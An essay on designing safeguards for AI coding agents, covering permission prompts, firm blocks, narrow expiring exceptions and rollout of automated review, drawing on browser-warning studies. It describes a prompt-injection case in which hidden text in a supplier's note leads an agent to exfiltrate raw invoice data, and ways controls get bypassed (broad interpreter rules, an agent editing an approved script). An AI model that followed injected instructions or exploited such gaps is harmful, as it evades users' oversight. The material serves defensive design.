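Even an accurate control will flag some actions, so the vendor has to decide what the user can do next. The options range from a warning that the user can ignore to a block that nobody can lift. A firmer control prevents more of the user's mistakes, but it also gives the user more reason to get rid of it when it's wrong.

### The forms a control can take

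A passive label describes an action without stopping it. A warning, such as an ordinary permission prompt, pauses the action until the user chooses whether to go ahead. A block with an override stops the action until someone takes a separate step to allow it. A firm block cannot be overridden while the control is on.

| Form | What the user can do | Cost when the control is wrong | Cost when the user is wrong |
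|---|---|---|---|
| Passive label | Carry on without responding | Almost none | The action has already gone ahead |
| Warning or permission prompt | Proceed with a click or two | A few seconds, and less attention for the next prompt | One careless click lets the harm through |
| Block that the user can override | Name the exact action and ask for it again | A minute's work, or a skipped step if nobody is there | Harm, but only after a deliberate request |
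| Block that an administrator can override | Ask a colleague | Hours or days of waiting | Little, if the administrator checks |
| Firm block | Nothing, unless they turn off or leave the control | The task fails, and the user may remove the whole control | None while the control is on |

Labels cause users little trouble mainly because people don't notice them. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which 60 people received simulated phishing emails. The attack fooled 90% of those who saw a passive warning in Internet Explorer, 45% of those who saw a warning in the same browser that interrupted them, and nobody who saw Firefox's interrupting warning.

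Users can override most blocks in Claude Code's automated review by specifically requesting the blocked action. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring the reviewer, asking the agent to "force-push this branch" authorises a force push, which can overwrite colleagues' work in a shared project, but asking it to "clean up the repo" doesn't. Even a user tired enough to press Enter at a prompt without reading it can hardly type that request without thinking about a force push.

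### What people do with real warnings

Before 2013, most evidence about browser warnings came from laboratories and was discouraging. In one study, 55% to 100% of participants clicked through a certificate warning, depending on the browser and the site. Akhawe and Felt instead studied what people did on their own computers. They collected reports of more than 25 million warnings, nearly all from May and June 2013, from Firefox and Chrome users who had agreed to share usage data.

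| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Faulty certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded most warnings of every kind except Chrome's certificate warning. This was partly sensible, because malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while a certificate warning often meant only that a website's owner had made a mistake.

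Chrome users ignored certificate warnings twice as often as Firefox users. False alarms don't explain the difference, since both groups were browsing the same web. One cause was that the study counted only warnings users could bypass, and Chrome gave users no way past 20% of its certificate errors, against 1% in Firefox. Those errors came from sites such as PayPal, where many people would have turned back anyway, so leaving them out raised Chrome's rate. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points between the browsers. The Firefox figure also comes from only 10,976 warnings, shown to people testing pre-release versions.

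In *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues showed Chrome users a copy of Firefox's warning to find out how much of the gap came from design. (SSL is the older name for the encryption behind HTTPS.) For ten days in August 2013, Chrome randomly assigned some users to one of seven versions of the warning, which appeared 130,754 times in all. Users clicked through 67.9% of the ordinary Chrome warnings and 56.1% of the Firefox copies, so appearance explains about 12 of the 37 points. Firefox also had a final confirmation box, where 15% of users turned back. Adding that box to Chrome might have removed another 8 points, which would put design's share of the gap at between a third and a half.

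Some design details made almost no difference to how many people clicked through. Removing the picture of a guard from the Firefox copy changed the click-through rate by 0.2 points, and adding a policeman to Chrome's warning raised its rate by one point. The Firefox copy took two clicks to pass, but 98% of the people who made the first click also made the second. Adding an "Are you sure?" button to a permission prompt would therefore probably stop few users.

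### Steering people who don't understand

In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a certificate warning that people would understand. They removed the technical terms, cut the text to one sentence and tested it in short surveys. One question asked whether ignoring the warning while checking email might let a hacker read the email or might infect the computer with malware. The share of people who answered correctly rose from 37.7% with Chrome's old text to 49.2% with the new text, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

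The new design increased adherence much more than the new text did. It made the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to proceed behind the word "Advanced". In a month-long experiment with users of pre-release Chrome, adherence was 30.9% with the old warning, 32.1% with the new text in the old design, and 58.3% with the new text in the new design. After Google released the new warning to everyone, adherence rose from 37% to 62%, and it was still 61% several months later.

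Felt and colleagues' Chrome experiment changed the buttons and hid the link for proceeding at the same time, so we can't tell how many people were persuaded to turn back and how many couldn't find the link. The researchers worried about this because they wanted to convince users, not trick them. They checked Chrome's help centre for complaints about a missing link and found none, but they couldn't count users who opened the page in another browser without complaining.

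Adherence is also an odd measure of success when most warnings are false. The researchers couldn't tell which warnings came from real attacks. If one in 100 did, and people responded to real and false warnings alike, the new design would have turned people away from 99 harmless pages for every extra attack it stopped. That may still be a good trade, because a stolen password can do much more harm than missing a page usually does. Website owners could also fix their certificates, and losing visitors gave them a reason to.

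Steering users towards a recommended choice seems acceptable when that choice is usually right and burdens them little, and when people who need the other choice can find it. Someone who doesn't understand a warning will choose something anyway, and two equally prominent buttons don't help them choose well. But an agent's vendor often asks because the user knows something the vendor doesn't, such as whether a database table is a disposable copy. If the design pushes everyone towards "No", the vendor loses that information. If "No" is nearly always right, the vendor can block the action and let users override the block in exceptional cases.

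### Experts who see the same warning every day

Felt and colleagues found no change in adherence to the new certificate warning between its release in August 2014 and January 2015. But most people in their study saw at most one certificate warning a month, so a typical user would have seen the new design at most about five times by January. A developer using an agent can see that many permission prompts in a few minutes.

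The 2013 data gives some reason to think experts heed warnings less often than other users. Linux users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, against 8.9% for Windows users, although Linux offers no special protection against phishing. People who ran Chrome's nightly test version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, against 23.2% on the ordinary version. The pattern isn't consistent, though, because Linux users clicked through Chrome's malware warning less often than Windows users did. People also dismissed the most common certificate error fastest and most often, which fits laboratory findings on habituation.

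Experts often know why a warning has appeared, so they may have good reasons to click through it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers know little about whether developers with more security knowledge approve agents' actions more carefully. None of these studies followed experts who saw the same steering design every day. Until one does, it is safer to assume that the effect wears off and to save prominent designs for rare warnings.

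### Firm blocks that have worked

Browsers already use firm blocks for some connections. *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)* (Hodges, 2012) is a standard that lets a website tell browsers to use only HTTPS for a set period. If the site's certificate then has any fault, the browser ends the connection and offers no way to continue, a policy called "no user recourse". Hodges argues that a click-through option would give attackers a way to trick users into a bad decision. The site's owner accepts this policy in advance by adopting HSTS.

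If the owner applies the policy to every subdomain and one of them doesn't support HTTPS, visitors can't reach that subdomain at all. If a company issues its own certificates, its employees' browsers will reject them. The company can stop these false alarms without turning off the protection by installing its root certificate, which tells the browsers to trust certificates the company has signed.

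Claude Code has a similar category called hard deny. Its built-in rule covers data exfiltration, meaning sending code or secrets outside the user's trusted environment. The reviewer refuses such an action even if the user explicitly asks for it. Anthropic says users who want to go ahead have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

A user who leaves auto mode can stay protected by switching to Manual mode with one keystroke and answering an ordinary prompt about the blocked command. Getting back is more awkward. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a session started with bypass mode available, the keystroke cycles through bypass mode before returning to auto mode. A user who stops one press early would then be working with almost no checks.

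According to the configuration guide, users can also remove the built-in exfiltration rule, perhaps by accident, by writing a personal hard-deny list that leaves out the entry `"$defaults"`. Users can't remove entries that an administrator has added through managed settings, so a company that needs a firm boundary should put it there.

### When a firm block drives people out

Google decided against a firm block for malware, even though its warnings were almost always right. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues explain in *Your Reputation Precedes You* (2014) that a determined user might turn off Safe Browsing, the service behind the warnings, and stay unprotected afterwards. Others might open the page in a browser that didn't block it.

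Across 3.9 million malware warnings in early 2014, users clicked through 25.4% of those about sites they had visited before, but only 13.1% of those about new sites. On some days they ignored more than half of the warnings about familiar sites. In a survey, people said a warning about a well-known site was probably a mistake, and they didn't seem to realise that attackers can infect reputable sites. Agents mostly work on projects their users know well, so developers may be just as confident that a block is wrong.

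The break-even formula gives a rough limit on how many people a firm block can drive away. Suppose a control catches 89% of dangerous actions, leaks of secrets make up 5% of those actions, and users wrongly override 40% of the blocks on leaks. Removing the override would raise the catch rate by 5% × 40%, or 2 points, to 91%. The change helps only if fewer than

1 − 0.89/0.91 ≈ 2.2%

of protected sessions turn the control off in response. If the rule stops harmless work in 1% of sessions, users are better protected even if all of those sessions leave. If it stops harmless work in 10% of sessions, the change backfires once about 22% of the affected sessions leave. This counts every dangerous action equally, so a vendor can accept more departures to prevent an especially harmful leak.

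Users who run into a mistaken block are less likely to bypass it if they have an easier fix. Suppose the reviewer stops the nightly updater from uploading its test report to the company's new server. If the block message gives the setting that lists the server as trusted, the owner can correct the mistake in one line instead of using the bypass flag. Like adding the company's root certificate, this changes what counts as trusted and leaves the rule on.

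The rule also has to be narrow. In Yan's study of people supervising an assistant, a third group wrote rules in advance for broad categories of consequence, setting each to "allow", "ask" or "never". Three of the categories included both actions that the task required and actions that overreached, so "never" would have blocked useful work. Choosing "ask" didn't help much either. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

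A rule that checks only the text of a command is a poor candidate for a firm block, because the same command can be safe in one project and destructive in another. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested approval systems on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where the command did harm in only one of the two. Systems that relied on the text blocked the command in harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false blocks, while observing the effects reduced both. The paper's own system, Caper, blocked the command in 1.0% of the harmless tasks.

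### Why people heed browser warnings but approve agent prompts

Browser users heeded most warnings. Firefox users, for example, clicked through only 7% of malware warnings. Claude Code users, by contrast, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts concern harmless actions, but Anthropic's testers also approved 86% of the dangerous commands planted in a test. The test's artificial setting may explain some of the difference. In one laboratory study of certificate warnings, 46% of participants said they clicked through because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

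How often people see a warning probably explains more about why they ignore it than how often it is a false alarm. Certificate warnings were often false but rare, and people still heeded about 60% of them after the redesign, so a warning with a high false-alarm rate can keep some influence if people seldom see it. Permission prompts are nearly always false alarms, and they are also common. Anthropic says developers have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to them.

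Refusing is also more disruptive with an agent than with a browser. A browser user who sees a warning can go back without understanding the threat and usually find the same information elsewhere. A developer who refuses a command stops work they asked for, and the prompt may not contain the facts they need to judge whether stopping is worthwhile.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better information helps. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into `report.csv`, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a prompt showing only the next step gives no hint of a problem.

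Eighty volunteers, 20 for each interface, made 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
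| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log was small enough to be due to chance. Unsafe requests were also far more common in the study than in ordinary work, which probably kept people alert.

New text hardly changed what people did in the certificate study, whereas more information changed it a lot here. This is probably because the certificate text described a general threat that most users couldn't check, while these prompts let people compare an action with an instruction they could see. But at 33 seconds each, 100 prompts a day would take 55 minutes, which few developers would put up with for long. One or two a day would take about a minute.

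### Matching the control to the action

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts an agent's actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. Under this framework, the agent is denied dangerous actions, allowed low-risk ones and required to ask a person about the rest. A vendor also needs to consider false blocks, because a firm block that is often wrong will drive users away however serious the danger.

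Anthropic's grading scale for severity gives 0 to a fully reversible change such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 to deleting rows from a production database, and 10 to irreversible harm across a whole company. For false blocks, the vendor can measure the share of sessions in which a rule stops harmless work. A reasonable ceiling is about 1% of sessions for all firm blocks combined, since five rules at 1% each could affect nearly 5%.

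Sometimes an action could be disastrous, but the control can't yet distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. If the user can't either, asking them won't help. The vendor or the customer can instead remove the access that makes the action dangerous until the control improves, for example by running the agent without production passwords.

Where the table lists a warning, the prompt should show whether the action is reversible. Salerno and colleagues also recommend letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action, so that the agent doesn't try another command that does the same thing.

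| Severity | Reversible? | False blocks | Control | Example action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | Any rate | Allow and log | Overwriting a scratch file |
| Medium | Yes, with some work | High | Allow, with a label on the result | Moving a package to a new major version on a separate branch |
| Medium | No | Low | Block until the user names the exact action | Discarding a day's unsaved changes with `git reset --hard` |
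| High | Partly, from a backup | Low | Block until an administrator approves | Deleting rows from a production database |
| High | No | High, but the user can judge | Warning that states the consequence | Sending a file of invoice data to an outside auditor |
| High | No | Below about 1% of sessions | Firm block, with a setting to correct mistakes | Uploading a secret key to an unknown server |
| High | No | High, and the user can't judge | Remove the access until the rule improves | Running an unfamiliar script that could reach production systems |

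## Designing exceptions that stay narrow and expire

When a control blocks legitimate work, the user will probably make an exception, whether or not the vendor has designed one. If they can't allow just the action they need, they can still turn off all the controls. So the vendor mainly gets to decide how broad the exception is and how long it lasts.

Let e be the share of dangerous actions in protected sessions that pass unchecked because of exceptions. Effective protection is then

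(1 − b)(1 − e)c

If 25% of sessions run in bypass mode (b) and the safeguards catch 89% of dangerous actions in the rest (c), effective protection is 67%. An exception that lets through 40% of the dangerous actions that would otherwise be caught (e) reduces protection to 40%, while one that lets through 2% reduces it to 65%. If the vendor allowed no exceptions and a tenth of protected sessions moved to bypass mode as a result, protection would be 60%. Allowing an exception is therefore better than allowing none as long as e is smaller than the share of protected sessions that would otherwise move to bypass mode.

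### What Android developers did when they could choose

Android 9, released in 2018, blocked unencrypted HTTP connections by default in apps built for that version. Developers could turn HTTP back on in a configuration file, for domains they named or for all domains. *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android* (Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues, 2021) examined 1,335,322 free apps and found 99,212 with a custom configuration file. Of those, 88.87% weakened Android's defaults, mostly by allowing HTTP.

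Developers have little reason to write the file unless a default gets in their way, so this doesn't mean that nearly nine in ten of all apps were less secure. The 565,910 apps built for Android 9 or later better show how many developers made an exception. About 15% of these apps allowed HTTP through the file, and 174,369 allowed it through an older one-line setting that covers all domains. Counting apps that used both only once, more than 40% had turned HTTP back on.

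Broad exceptions were also more common than narrow ones. In the configuration files, 61,125 apps allowed HTTP for all domains and 35,072 allowed it for named domains, and some did both. Many other apps allowed it for all domains through the one-line setting.

Oltrogge and colleagues found 1,609 apps whose developers had copied a broad exception from the documentation of MoPub, an advertising library. The exception allowed HTTP everywhere except at `example.com`, a placeholder the developers had left unchanged. An agent vendor should expect users to paste whatever exceptions appear in its error messages and help pages, so those exceptions need to be narrow.

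Other exceptions were unnecessary. In 8,935 apps, developers had allowed HTTP for a domain that already supported HTTPS, such as `google.com` or `facebook.com`. The vendor could have caught these by testing the HTTPS address when the developer wrote the exception.

Developers also left test settings in finished apps. At least 41 apps trusted certificates from tools used to inspect an app's traffic. The file has a separate section for such settings, which 10,085 apps used, and Android ignores that section in published apps. This is a good model for agents, because a user who needs a loose rule for an afternoon's testing shouldn't have to remember to remove it.

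Narrow exceptions can also be harder to write correctly. In 1,310 apps, the developer had entered a full web address where Android expected only a domain name. The apps built without errors, but Android ignored the setting. A developer who finds that a narrow exception does nothing may well allow every domain instead. An agent should check a new rule as the user writes it and show which recent actions the rule would have allowed.

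The broad exceptions put user data at risk. The researchers installed 20 randomly chosen apps that allowed HTTP, and 13 sent user data over it. Of another 20 chosen as likely to handle sensitive data, 11 sent login details over HTTP. Popular apps, including WhatsApp and several of Google's, also made exceptions, so developers' inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

### Why a list of trusted places can still be too broad

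An exception for a named domain is safer than one for every domain, but it can still allow too much. Websites have this problem with Content Security Policy, which lists the places a page may load scripts from. *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues, 2016) examined 26,011 different policies from Google's search index and found that 94.72% gave no protection against scripts injected by an attacker.

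Most of these policies contained an exception that defeated their purpose. Among those meant to restrict scripts, 87.63% used the keyword `unsafe-inline` without a safeguard. This keyword lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Many sites would have had to rewrite large parts of their pages to work without it.

The researchers could also get round 51% of the 2,437 policies that had no such obvious flaw, often because of a domain on the list. When a site trusts a domain for scripts, it trusts every script the domain serves. Some domains return a script that includes text from the web address used to request it, so an attacker can put a command in the address and have a trusted domain send it back in the script. The researchers found weaknesses in 14 of the 15 domains that sites most often trusted for scripts.

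Long lists of hosts were much less safe than short ones. The median policy listed 12 hosts. If each had an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, there would be a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) that at least one was.

Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google recommended trusting individual scripts instead of the places they come from. The site marks each approved script with a nonce, a single-use code that an attacker can't guess, and the browser runs only scripts with the right code. An agent vendor can similarly let users approve one script instead of the program that runs it.

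An exception can also become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Roth, Barron and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the policies of 10,000 highly ranked domains over time. They found that attackers could bypass even secure-looking allowlists by registering listed domains that had expired or that the site's owner had mistyped. If exceptions expire, the owner has to review the list from time to time.

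### How long an exception should last

When someone clicks through a certificate warning, the browser stores the decision. In February 2016, eight major browsers had four different rules for how long to keep it, and most vendors seem to have chosen whatever was easiest to build. Safari on iPhones kept it forever. Chrome had originally kept it until the browser restarted, which for the average user was a little less than a day.

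In *A Week to Remember* (2016), Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six exception durations. They let the experiment run for three months so that even the longest exceptions had begun to expire, then recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days. They measured adherence and "regret", their term for when someone overrides a warning but later heeds the same one.

| Chrome remembered the exception for | Adherence | Regret |
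|---|---|---|
| One browser session | 56.4% | 16.0% |
| One day | 63.0% | 15.7% |
| Three days | 66.8% | 17.4% |
| One week | 69.9% | 20.6% |
| One month | 74.4% | 25.6% |
| Three months | 75.3% | 25.9% |

Chrome 45 adopted the one-week rule in September 2015. Weinberger and Felt would accept at most five percentage points more regret than under the old rule, and one week gave the highest adherence within that limit. They acknowledge that another company could reasonably choose differently. Across 9.3 million warnings after launch, adherence was 71.8% and regret was 18.2%.

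Adherence could have risen without people becoming more careful. Of every 100 warnings under the session rule, users heeded about 56 and overrode 44. If a one-week memory removed 20 repeat warnings that users would have overridden again, they would heed 56 of the remaining 80, or 70%, without changing their behaviour. Removing those 20 interruptions is still worthwhile and may keep people from learning to ignore warnings, but the experiment didn't measure how many attacks users avoided.

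The same effect could help explain why Firefox users heeded more certificate warnings than Chrome users in 2013, even after researchers accounted for the warnings' design. Firefox stored exceptions permanently by default, so its users saw fewer repeat warnings.

Regret is also hard to interpret. Someone who turns back after three months may have realised the first decision was a mistake, or may no longer need the site. Weinberger and Felt treat both measures as rough stand-ins for what users want.

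Chrome also ends an exception early if it receives a valid certificate from the site. Suppose someone on hotel Wi-Fi clicks through a warning that an attacker caused. When they open the site again at home, Chrome receives the real certificate and deletes the exception, so it will warn them if the attacker returns. A site with a permanently faulty certificate never triggers this rule, so its visitors don't see extra warnings.

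Chrome also ties each exception to a fingerprint of the faulty certificate, a code calculated from its contents. Approving one faulty certificate for a site doesn't approve a different one.

Many users don't know how long their exceptions last. In surveys several months after the change, 49% of Australians and 60% of Americans said they didn't know how long Chrome would remember a decision. About half of each group wanted Chrome to remember it only while they were using the site. An agent's prompt should therefore state the exception's end date.

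Chrome later let exceptions to its HTTP warnings last 15 days, and each visit restarts the 15 days. Under that rule, a nightly job's exception would never expire, because each run would renew it. Exceptions for scheduled jobs therefore need a fixed end date.

### Broad allow-rules in Claude Code

Users of coding agents have made the same kind of broad exceptions as Android developers. In Anthropic's June 2026 figures, 49.5% of Claude Code users had a hand-written allow-rule, 5% allowed any command, and 43% had interpreter rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. It is unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote rules. About 97% of the rule-writers had a very broad rule in the first case, and about half did in the second.

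The Python rule allows `python -c`, which runs any code passed to it. The rule also lets the agent write and run a new script.

Claude Code splits compound commands and checks each part, so the rule wouldn't cover the `rm` command in `python build.py && rm -rf data`. But it would still allow a Python script that deletes the `data` folder itself. Similarly, a rule that blocks the agent's file tools from opening a password file doesn't stop a Python script from opening it, as Anthropic warns in its permissions documentation.

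Other programs that run commands create the same problem. In Anthropic's example, a rule for `devbox run *`, which starts commands in a development environment, also covers `devbox run rm -rf .`. The documentation recommends a separate rule for each command the user wants to run this way. Separate rules are safer, but a user tired of prompts has a reason to write the wildcard instead.

In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside broad permission rules, including blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters, and rules for commands that run a package manager's scripts. Narrow rules such as `Bash(npm test)` still apply. Anthropic explains that if the broad rules applied too, the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the reviewing model. The broad rules stay in the user's settings file.

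This is a sensible way to introduce automated review, because users who go back don't have to rebuild their settings and so have less reason to refuse the new mode. But the old rules can return just when a user wants closer control. Suppose automated review blocks a Python command, and the user switches to Manual mode to check it personally. If `Bash(python:*)` is in their settings, the command can now run without a prompt.

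Headless runs are even more exposed because they start in Manual mode by default. A nightly job with this rule can therefore run any Python code without a person or model checking it. Claude Code sets the rule aside only if the owner selects auto mode.

Anthropic also concedes that its list of broad rules will never be complete. For example, a general list could easily omit a rule for a company's own `./run` tool that passes its arguments to Python. The vendor could look for such rules by checking its logs for how many different commands each rule has allowed.

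It could then offer to replace a broad rule with narrow ones based on how the user has used it. The user should confirm the replacement, since a long record of approvals may include some they gave without reading.

### Helping users choose a narrow scope

Users who write their own rules may not write good ones. In Yan's study, the 35 people who set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" blocked only about 40% of the overreaching actions, less than either of the other groups. After statistical correction, only the difference from the group asked about every action was reliable.

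Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 67% of the overreaching actions that these rules sent back to them, compared with 40% and 46% in the other two groups. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the study can't show this. The groups also saw different prompts, because actions covered by a "never" rule didn't produce one.

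The breadth of the categories can't fully explain why participants chose "ask" over "never". For private data, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", even though every action in that category was overreach and "never" would have blocked nothing useful. People setting a rule in advance don't know which cases it will cover and may not want to commit themselves.

Yan suggests narrower rules, for example by recipient or amount, and one-time exceptions for unusual cases. *Options, Not Clicks* (May 2026) tested something similar with 16 people who used AI agents. Its system, ConLeash, waits until the agent makes a request and then offers permissions of different scope. If the agent asks to read one file, the user can allow that file, its folder or a larger part of the project. The agent has to ask again before going beyond that permission.

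Participants granted standing permission more often when they could limit its scope. Each participant used both ConLeash and an ordinary prompt, on different tasks. Standing permissions with a limited scope made up 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, while standing permissions for a whole tool made up 13.3% with the ordinary prompt. The limited permissions covered 41.9% of the agent's later actions, so users didn't have to answer again for those.

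Adding standing permissions is an improvement only if they are narrow enough. The researchers also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which the agent went beyond an earlier permission 291 times. ConLeash caught 278 of these cases, while permission for a whole tool caught none. Claude Code's automated review caught six, because it judges whether an action is dangerous, not whether it goes beyond what the user allowed before. Many of the 285 cases it missed may have been harmless, so these counts don't measure how much damage each control would prevent.

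The two studies differ in their participants, tasks and measures, and the ConLeash study was small and run by the people who built the system. Still, they suggest that people choose scope better when they have a real request in front of them. A vendor can let users create exceptions at the moment of a block, with a narrow option already filled in. ConLeash doesn't yet support time limits such as "allow for today", so the vendor would have to add the end date.

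### Turning "allow python" into a narrow exception

Suppose the nightly dependency updater has the rule `Bash(python:*)` because its update command lists different packages every night. The owner can replace the rule with an exception that has four limits.

| Limit | With "allow python" | With the narrow exception | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Any Python code | One approved update script | An exact allow-rule and a fingerprint check |
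| Folder | Anywhere the owner's account can write | The job's own copy of the project | The sandbox |
| Network | Any address | The package registry | The sandbox |
| Time | Permanent | 30 days | The script that launches the job |

The owner first changes the update script to read the package names from the manifest. The command is then the same every night, so the owner can allow exactly `python scripts/update_deps.py`. In Claude Code, a rule without an asterisk matches only the exact command it names.

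The agent could still edit the script and then run it. To prevent this, the owner can add a hook, a check that Claude Code runs before each command. The hook compares the script's fingerprint with the approved version's and blocks the command if the script has changed. It must also check the project files that the script imports, because the agent could put new code in those.

The job also runs the project's tests, so limiting the script isn't enough. Because the tests run code that the agent may have just changed, permission to run them can be almost as broad as permission to run Python. The sandbox has to limit what that code can do. If the job has its own copy of the project and keeps the package manager's cache in that copy, the sandbox can block writes everywhere else without breaking the install.

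The network limit allows connections only to the package registry. Anyone can publish on a public registry, so allowing one has the same weakness as trusting a whole web domain. A company can reduce the risk by running an internal registry that holds only packages it has approved. The job also has to reach the company's code host to open its pull request. The scheduler can open it after the agent finishes, so the agent's own commands never need access to that host.

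Claude Code saves shell permissions permanently, so the owner has to add the time limit. One way is to keep the exception in a separate settings file that the launch script loads with the `--settings` flag only until the end date.

No study has tested how long an agent's exception should last, but Chrome's one week is probably too short, because a nightly job may fail when its exception expires, whereas a Chrome user only has to click again. Suppose each renewal carries a 2% chance that the owner gives up and adds the bypass flag. With weekly renewals, the chance of that within a year is 1 − 0.98⁵², or 65%. With a 30-day limit, which means about 12 renewals a year, it is about 22%. Renewing every three months would cut it to 8%, but a bad exception could then last three times as long. Thirty days is a reasonable starting point, and the vendor can adjust it after measuring how often owners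 renew and how often they give up.

The job should also warn its owner before the exception expires. Starting a week before the end date, it can put a notice at the top of its morning pull request, where the owner will see it. The notice should list what the job used the exception for and let the owner renew it in one step. If the job hasn't used the exception all month, the system can let it lapse, much as Chrome removes an exception that a site no longer needs.

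Some nights the agent will still need to run something the exception doesn't cover. For example, it may write a short script to resolve a conflict between two packages. The owner can allow for this by starting the job in auto mode. The rule for the approved command stays in effect because it has no wildcard. The new script goes to the reviewing model, and the sandbox limits both the command and the script.

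Few owners would write a narrow, expiring exception by hand while trying to fix a failed job. The record of a blocked run already contains the command, the folder and the address the agent tried to reach, so the vendor can use these to draft the exception. It can then add an end date and include the draft in the failure message for the owner to check.

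## Scheduling the change and moving existing users

The owner of a nightly job can approve an exception in advance only if they hear about the new rule before it stops the job. So a vendor has to plan who gets the rule first, how much notice each group needs, and what to do about users who have already chosen a different setting.

### How Anthropic rolled out automated review

Anthropic first released automated review as an opt-in research preview in the week of 23 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says the preview started on the Team plan, where developers had to turn it on with a launch flag, and that Enterprise and API customers would get the same option within days. Administrators could forbid it in settings. Pro subscribers got the option in May, according to Anthropic's *Week 21 · May 18–22, 2026* (2026).

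Some companies made automated review the default before Anthropic did so for a whole plan in August. Garner Health's administrators, for example, made it the default for all 550 employees.

| Date in 2026 | Who | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23–27 March | Team plan | Users could turn it on |
| 18–22 May | Pro plan | Users could turn it on |
| 1–5 June | Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms | Users could turn it on with an environment variable |
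| 14 August | Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans | Default for new sessions |
| 25 September | Cloud platforms, and users with telemetry off | Default for interactive sessions |
| 28 September | Every plan, including Enterprise and API customers | Default for interactive sessions |
| Late October | Most other Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans | Default for new sessions |

Some Individual and Team users could try the feature over a period of about 20 weeks, but the whole group had only seven days' notice of the new default, from 7 to 14 August. Enterprise and API customers had 52 days' notice. Anthropic had planned to move them within about a month, so the move was roughly three weeks late. Customers who had prepared for early September lost little by the delay, whereas Chrome's HTTP warning came early and gave site owners less time to prepare. Moving a date later breaks fewer jobs than moving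 it earlier.

Anthropic also removed a cost before each change. The reviewing model uses extra tokens, the units of text that vendors bill for. Anthropic stopped charging individual and Team subscribers for them on 7 August, a week before their default changed. According to Anthropic's changelog, it moved the review for Enterprise and API customers to its own servers, at no extra charge, on 19 September. Their default changed nine days later. If a customer's network equipment interferes with the review, Claude Code may still fall back, with a notice, to checks that the customer pays for. A safety default that raises the bill gives customers a reason to turn it off, so it makes sense to settle the price before changing the default.

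By early December, interactive Claude Code sessions for Enterprise and API customers started with automated review unless someone had set another mode. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American law on health records. For the other Claude apps, Anthropic said it would email Enterprise administrators before changing their default.

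On 29 September, Anthropic made automated review the starting mode for headless runs on cloud platforms and for those with telemetry off, but on 16 October it moved them back to Manual. Anthropic's changelog includes no reason for the reversal. Manual is the stricter mode for a headless run because nobody is there to approve actions. Someone who set up a nightly updater during those 17 days may have found after the next update that it could no longer install packages. Anthropic would also have had trouble noticing such failures, since sessions with telemetry off don't send it usage data. It is safer to move such runs last, after the vendor has seen the change work in sessions it can measure.

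### Four ways to treat existing users

A vendor can let existing users keep the old default, ask them once whether they want the new one, switch them to it but let them switch back, or switch them permanently. How much protection each option provides depends on what unhappy users do next.

Suppose a quarter of existing sessions run in bypass mode and stay there whatever the vendor does. Half of the remaining sessions move to the new default if the vendor asks users to switch. If the vendor instead moves all the remaining sessions, users dislike the new default enough to leave it in 10% of them. Those users return to the old default if they can, and otherwise switch to bypass mode. The table shows the resulting effective protection.

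| What the vendor does | Replacing prompts with automated review (catch rate 13.6% to 89%) | Tightening automated review (89% to 95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps existing users on the old default | 10% | 67% |
| Asks them once | 38% | 69% |
| Moves them, with a way back | 61% | 71% |
| Moves them, with no way back | 60% | 64% |

When the old default is weak, moving existing users to the new one matters far more than letting them switch back. But if the old default is already good, the change helps only if users can return to it. Otherwise they end up less protected than if the vendor had done nothing. The 50% and 10% are assumptions, but the ranking in the second column stays the same as long as more than about 6% of protected sessions would go to bypass mode.

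Vendors should let users who don't want the stricter default return to the old one. If a vendor tells users only that checks have become stricter, and the only way out they can find is the bypass flag, they effectively don't have that option.

Anthropic treated existing users differently depending on their current settings. Users who had never set a mode moved to automated review, saw a notice the first time, and could return to Manual with a keystroke or a line in their settings. Users who had stored another default kept it, though Claude Code asked those on individual and Team plans once whether they wanted to switch. Modes pinned by an administrator did not change.

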